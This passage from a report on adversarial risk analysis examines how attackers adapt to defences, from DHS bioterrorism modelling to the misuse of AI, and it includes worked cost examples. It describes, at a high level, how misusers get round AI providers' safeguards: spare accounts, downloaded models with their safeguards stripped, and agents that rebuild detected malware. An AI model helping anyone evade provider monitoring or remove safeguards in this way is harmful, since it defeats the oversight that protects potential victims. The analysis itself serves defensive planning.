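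They also point out that intelligence agencies already make such judgements, but express them in words rather than numbers. In 1951, American analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

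Both sides accept that terrorists adapt, but they disagree about whether the probability of an attack should be an input to the analysis or an output. Updating the experts' estimates is reasonable when DHS is considering one or two new defences. With ten possible defences, each of which DHS could buy or not, there are 1,024 combinations, too many for experts to rethink the terrorists' plans for each. A model can handle that many, but its results are useful only if its assumptions about the attacker are roughly correct. The committee's models assume that the attacker reliably makes the most damaging choice, which Aum Shinrikyo did not.

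A limitation that matters more for this report is that the committee's alternatives leave out campaigns, which Danzig had advised planners to prepare for. To simplify the analysis, the committee advised DHS to drop the stage of the tree that dealt with multiple attacks, and in the three-stage model the attacker moves only once. The attacker can therefore react to the defences but not to the results of an earlier attack.

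### Estimating what an opponent will do

Game theory is the usual tool for analysing opponents who react to each other. Its classical form assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows its own, which is seldom true of a company and the criminals attacking it. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe an alternative without this assumption in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. They also object that game theory tends to lead to expensive protection against the worst an opponent could do, when many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating.

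Adversarial risk analysis takes one side's point of view, here the defender's. The defender writes down a range of possibilities for what the attacker wants, believes and can do. A computer draws one combination from these ranges, works out which attack would suit that attacker best, and repeats this many times. If attacking through a supplier comes out best in 700 of 1,000 runs, the defender forecasts a 70% chance of that attack. To assess a new defence, the defender reruns the analysis with it in place, so the forecast changes with the defence.

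Banks and colleagues distinguish between a defender's uncertainty about whether a particular attack would succeed, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker makes decisions. The last is the hardest to handle, because an attacker might calculate carefully, copy what worked for somebody else or choose almost at random. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) still keeps to a fairly simple case, with a single attacker who maximises expected gain and does not expect the defender to think strategically.

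*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff. One threat is a competitor who might try to overload the company's website, and the paper models that competitor as a decision-maker. It treats fires and computer viruses as random hazards, on the grounds that most viruses spread indiscriminately. This is close to the difference between the gang and the abandoned program, and it shows that an analyst can use both methods in one assessment. But the analyst has to classify each threat correctly. Malware that GTG-20006's agents rebuild whenever a security product detects it should no longer be treated as a random hazard.

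### A defence that moves the attack

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. A company expects one attack a year. An attack by email costs $10 million on average, and an attack through a supplier costs $8 million. Based on past cases, experts estimate a 75% chance that the attacker uses email, so the expected loss is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = $9.5 million. A defence that halves the harm from email attacks would cost $2 million a year.

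The expected loss falls to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 = $5.75 million if the probabilities stay fixed, but only to $8 million if every attacker moves to the supplier.

Adversarial risk analysis gives a figure in between. Suppose the company thinks that 80% of the attackers who would have used email will notice the defence. Switching to the supplier would gain them $3 million more than staying with email, minus the cost of learning the new route, which the company thinks is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $4 million. The company therefore expects three-quarters of those who notice to switch, which is 60% of the email attackers. This raises the share of attacks through the supplier from 25% to 70%.

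| Assumption about attackers | Attacks through the supplier | Expected loss with the defence | Benefit before paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 25% | $5.75 million | $3.75 million |
| Some notice and switch | 70% | $7.1 million | $2.4 million |
| Everybody switches | 100% | $8 million | $1.5 million |

The defence saves far more than it costs if no attackers react, barely more if some switch, and less than it costs if they all do. It could even increase the harm. If supplier attacks cost $12 million and most attackers had used email only because it was easier, the expected loss would rise from $10.5 million to $12 million once every attacker had switched.

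Suppose the company instead spends the money on recovery plans that cut the cost of both kinds of attack by a quarter. If the probabilities of attack stay fixed, this saves about $2.4 million, less than the email defence. But it gives attackers no new reason to change routes, so the saving should remain after they react. When attackers can switch routes easily, a weaker defence that covers every route can do more good than a stronger one that covers only one.

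Attackers can also stay on the same route and improve their methods. The forum post *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity* calls this "escalating", as opposed to "switching". If the attackers rewrote their emails so that the defence reduced the harm by only a quarter, the defence would save about $1.9 million, even if none of them switched to the supplier.

An assessment that allows for an attacker's reactions still needs good estimates of the probability of attack. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, Banks describes an exercise at the US Food and Drug Administration that compared four defences against smallpox, from stockpiling vaccine to vaccinating almost everyone. The analysts gave each defence its own probabilities of attack, including a 5% chance of a smallpox attack if the government only stockpiled vaccine and a 1% chance if it vaccinated almost everyone. They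 ran 100 simulations of the costs, and stockpiling had the lowest expected loss in 99 of them. With higher probabilities, including a 30% chance of attack under stockpiling, it had the lowest expected loss in only 15.

No intelligence analyst had contributed to the original probabilities. The exercise also counted only smallpox attacks, so a terrorist who switched to anthrax because of the vaccine would have been recorded as "no attack". Banks warns that protecting one target may just shift the threat, which gives each potential victim a perverse incentive to be the second-softest target. A company that diverts its attackers to a competitor protects itself but does little to reduce the total harm.

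### Whether AI assessments count campaigns

People who assess AI misuse face the same choice between counting attacks and following an attacker. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the assessment into three stages, whose initials give the framework its name:

- **Plausibility:** whether someone can use the AI system for a particular harmful purpose at all, even once.
- **Performance:** how well, how reliably and how cheaply it serves that purpose, compared with other tools.
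- **Observed use:** whether people really use it that way, who they are and how often they do it.

The plausibility stage requires only one successful demonstration. Performance tests cover many attempts, but the attempts usually don't build on one another. Goldstein and Sastry cite an experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by an AI model. The AI's letters received replies only slightly less often. This is good evidence about one round of letters, but somebody running a real campaign of fake constituent letters would see which ones got replies and write the next batch accordingly.

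The third stage comes closest to describing a campaign because it includes frequency, but frequency alone can't distinguish one persistent attacker from many casual ones. Suppose 20 unconnected people each make one attempt with a 5% chance of success. On average, one attempt succeeds. If a single gang makes all 20 attempts, and its chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each time, it can expect 2.9 successes. To tell these cases apart, investigators have to connect the attempts, which is hard when an operator opens a new account for each small step, as the ScopeCreep developer did.

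Goldstein and Sastry recognise part of the problem when they write that fixed benchmarks are limited because real performance often requires adapting to changing conditions. They add that experiments may leave out the defences an attacker would meet, and that even good performance tests leave it uncertain how attackers and defences will interact. Fixed tests of an AI model's safeguards can likewise understate what a persistent attacker will achieve.

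The framework can still cover campaigns, because the assessor decides which harmful use to examine. Instead of a single act such as "write a fraudulent email", the assessor could choose "defraud a company over a month while it updates its filters" and apply the same three stages. Testing the campaign would be slower and more expensive, since somebody has to play the company. Even AISI's hardest cyber test had no defenders who responded. The framework deals mainly with people using AI, so assessors would need to extend it to agents that do some of the adapting themselves.

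### Which part of the loop a defence slows

Under the simple model of severity, the harm after a first strike depends on how many more attempts the attacker can make, what share of them succeed and how much harm each success causes. Defences against a campaign can reduce any of these.

| Defence | What it does to the attacker | How the attacker may react |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Lengthen the loop while the attacker looks for another account or model | Keep spare accounts, or use a downloaded model |
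| Shared intelligence | Warns the next victims about a method | Reach them before the warning does, or change the method |
| Faster patching | Closes a route that has worked | Look for another flaw |
| Hidden detection and decoys | Make results harder to interpret | Check the results in another way |
| Arrests | Remove the people in control and what they have learned | Work from a country that protects them |
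| Backups and recovery plans | Reduce the harm from each success | Attack the backups |

Bans reduce an attacker's attempts more when the attacker's loop is short. Suppose a company bans an attacker after every attempt, and finding a new account takes a day. An attacker whose loop normally takes a week makes one-eighth fewer attempts, while one whose loop takes an hour makes 96% fewer. Bans should therefore hinder automated attackers most, unless they have also automated the supply of accounts. One drawback of a ban is that the attacker learns the company has noticed something.

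Defenders need to warn other potential targets before the attacker reaches them. GTG-50020 tried one method on about thirty AI companies in about four days. If it moved at a steady pace, a warning sent after one day would have reached about 22 of the companies in time, while one sent after three days would have reached only seven or eight.

Patching makes a successful attack less useful to the attacker. In the three-route example, closing the open route after the first success removes all the advantage of feedback. But a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and exploit_agent used newly released patches to find its targets. Protection depends on how soon people install the patch rather than how soon the developer publishes it.

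Defenders can also interfere with what the attacker observes, for instance by hiding detections from agents like those GTG-20006 used. Similarly, the committee that reviewed the bioterrorism assessment reasoned that a government cannot hide large investments but may be able to hide how well it could limit the damage from an attack. Hiding this is worthwhile if knowing it would change which attack the terrorists preferred.

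Arrests can end a campaign, as they did for Aum, because they remove the controller, not just one of its tools. Police action that leaves the controller free can make things worse, as it did when the ransomware gang ALPHV responded by turning to hospitals.

Bans, warnings and arrests that come after the first strike cannot undo the damage. Against an attack like NotPetya, a company depends on patches it installed earlier and backups it already has.

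### Hosted and downloaded models

An AI provider's power to interrupt the loop depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on computers the provider controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can examine or refuse those requests, change the safeguards quickly, or close the attacker's account. Because the attacker has no copy of the model, they lose access when the account closes.

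When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file and run it on their own computer. Their requests don't reach the developer, so it can't monitor them or close an account. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make an attacker install it or delete the old one. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams with the weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Weights can also leak online without a public release, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after the company made them available to researchers on request.

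Without a provider's records, investigators have to look for evidence of misuse elsewhere. Goldstein and Sastry suggest public sources, leaked chat logs and discussions on criminal forums. These can reveal that a group uses a certain model, but usually later than a provider would have known. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on rented computers can still lose access to them if the rental company discovers the misuse.

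Keeping the most capable models hosted therefore preserves a useful defence, but perhaps only for a while. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build a given model, the chance grows that one will release it without restrictions.

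### Adapting after the model is out

For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues want societies to put more effort into adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They compare this to road safety in Britain, where speed limits and public campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths even though people kept driving.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to the point at which it interrupts the harm. They give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for instance by keeping employees' contact details private. They also count punishment as avoidance, because its main purpose is to discourage people from trying. Defence makes the emails less likely to work if they arrive, through training, warning tools and limits on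 how many people can open sensitive files. Remedy applies if the criminal gets in, when false documents among the real ones can reduce the value of what is stolen.

Remedies have an advantage against attackers who switch methods. Spare capacity in a power grid and plans for rapid repair help whether the attackers got in through an email or a supplier, and whether they used a hosted model or a downloaded one. The recovery plans in the invented example had the same advantage, but they looked weaker than the email defence until the attackers switched.

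Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting, which is broader than any of these measures. This means defenders need their own feedback loop, in which they notice a new kind of harm, choose a response and put it into practice. If a hospital takes a year to approve a new backup system, its loop takes at least a year, however good the system is.

Attackers will also study the remedies, as did the activist who tampered with a victim's backups. Companies that rely on backups therefore need at least one copy that an intruder can't reach, and they need to test it before restoring from it.
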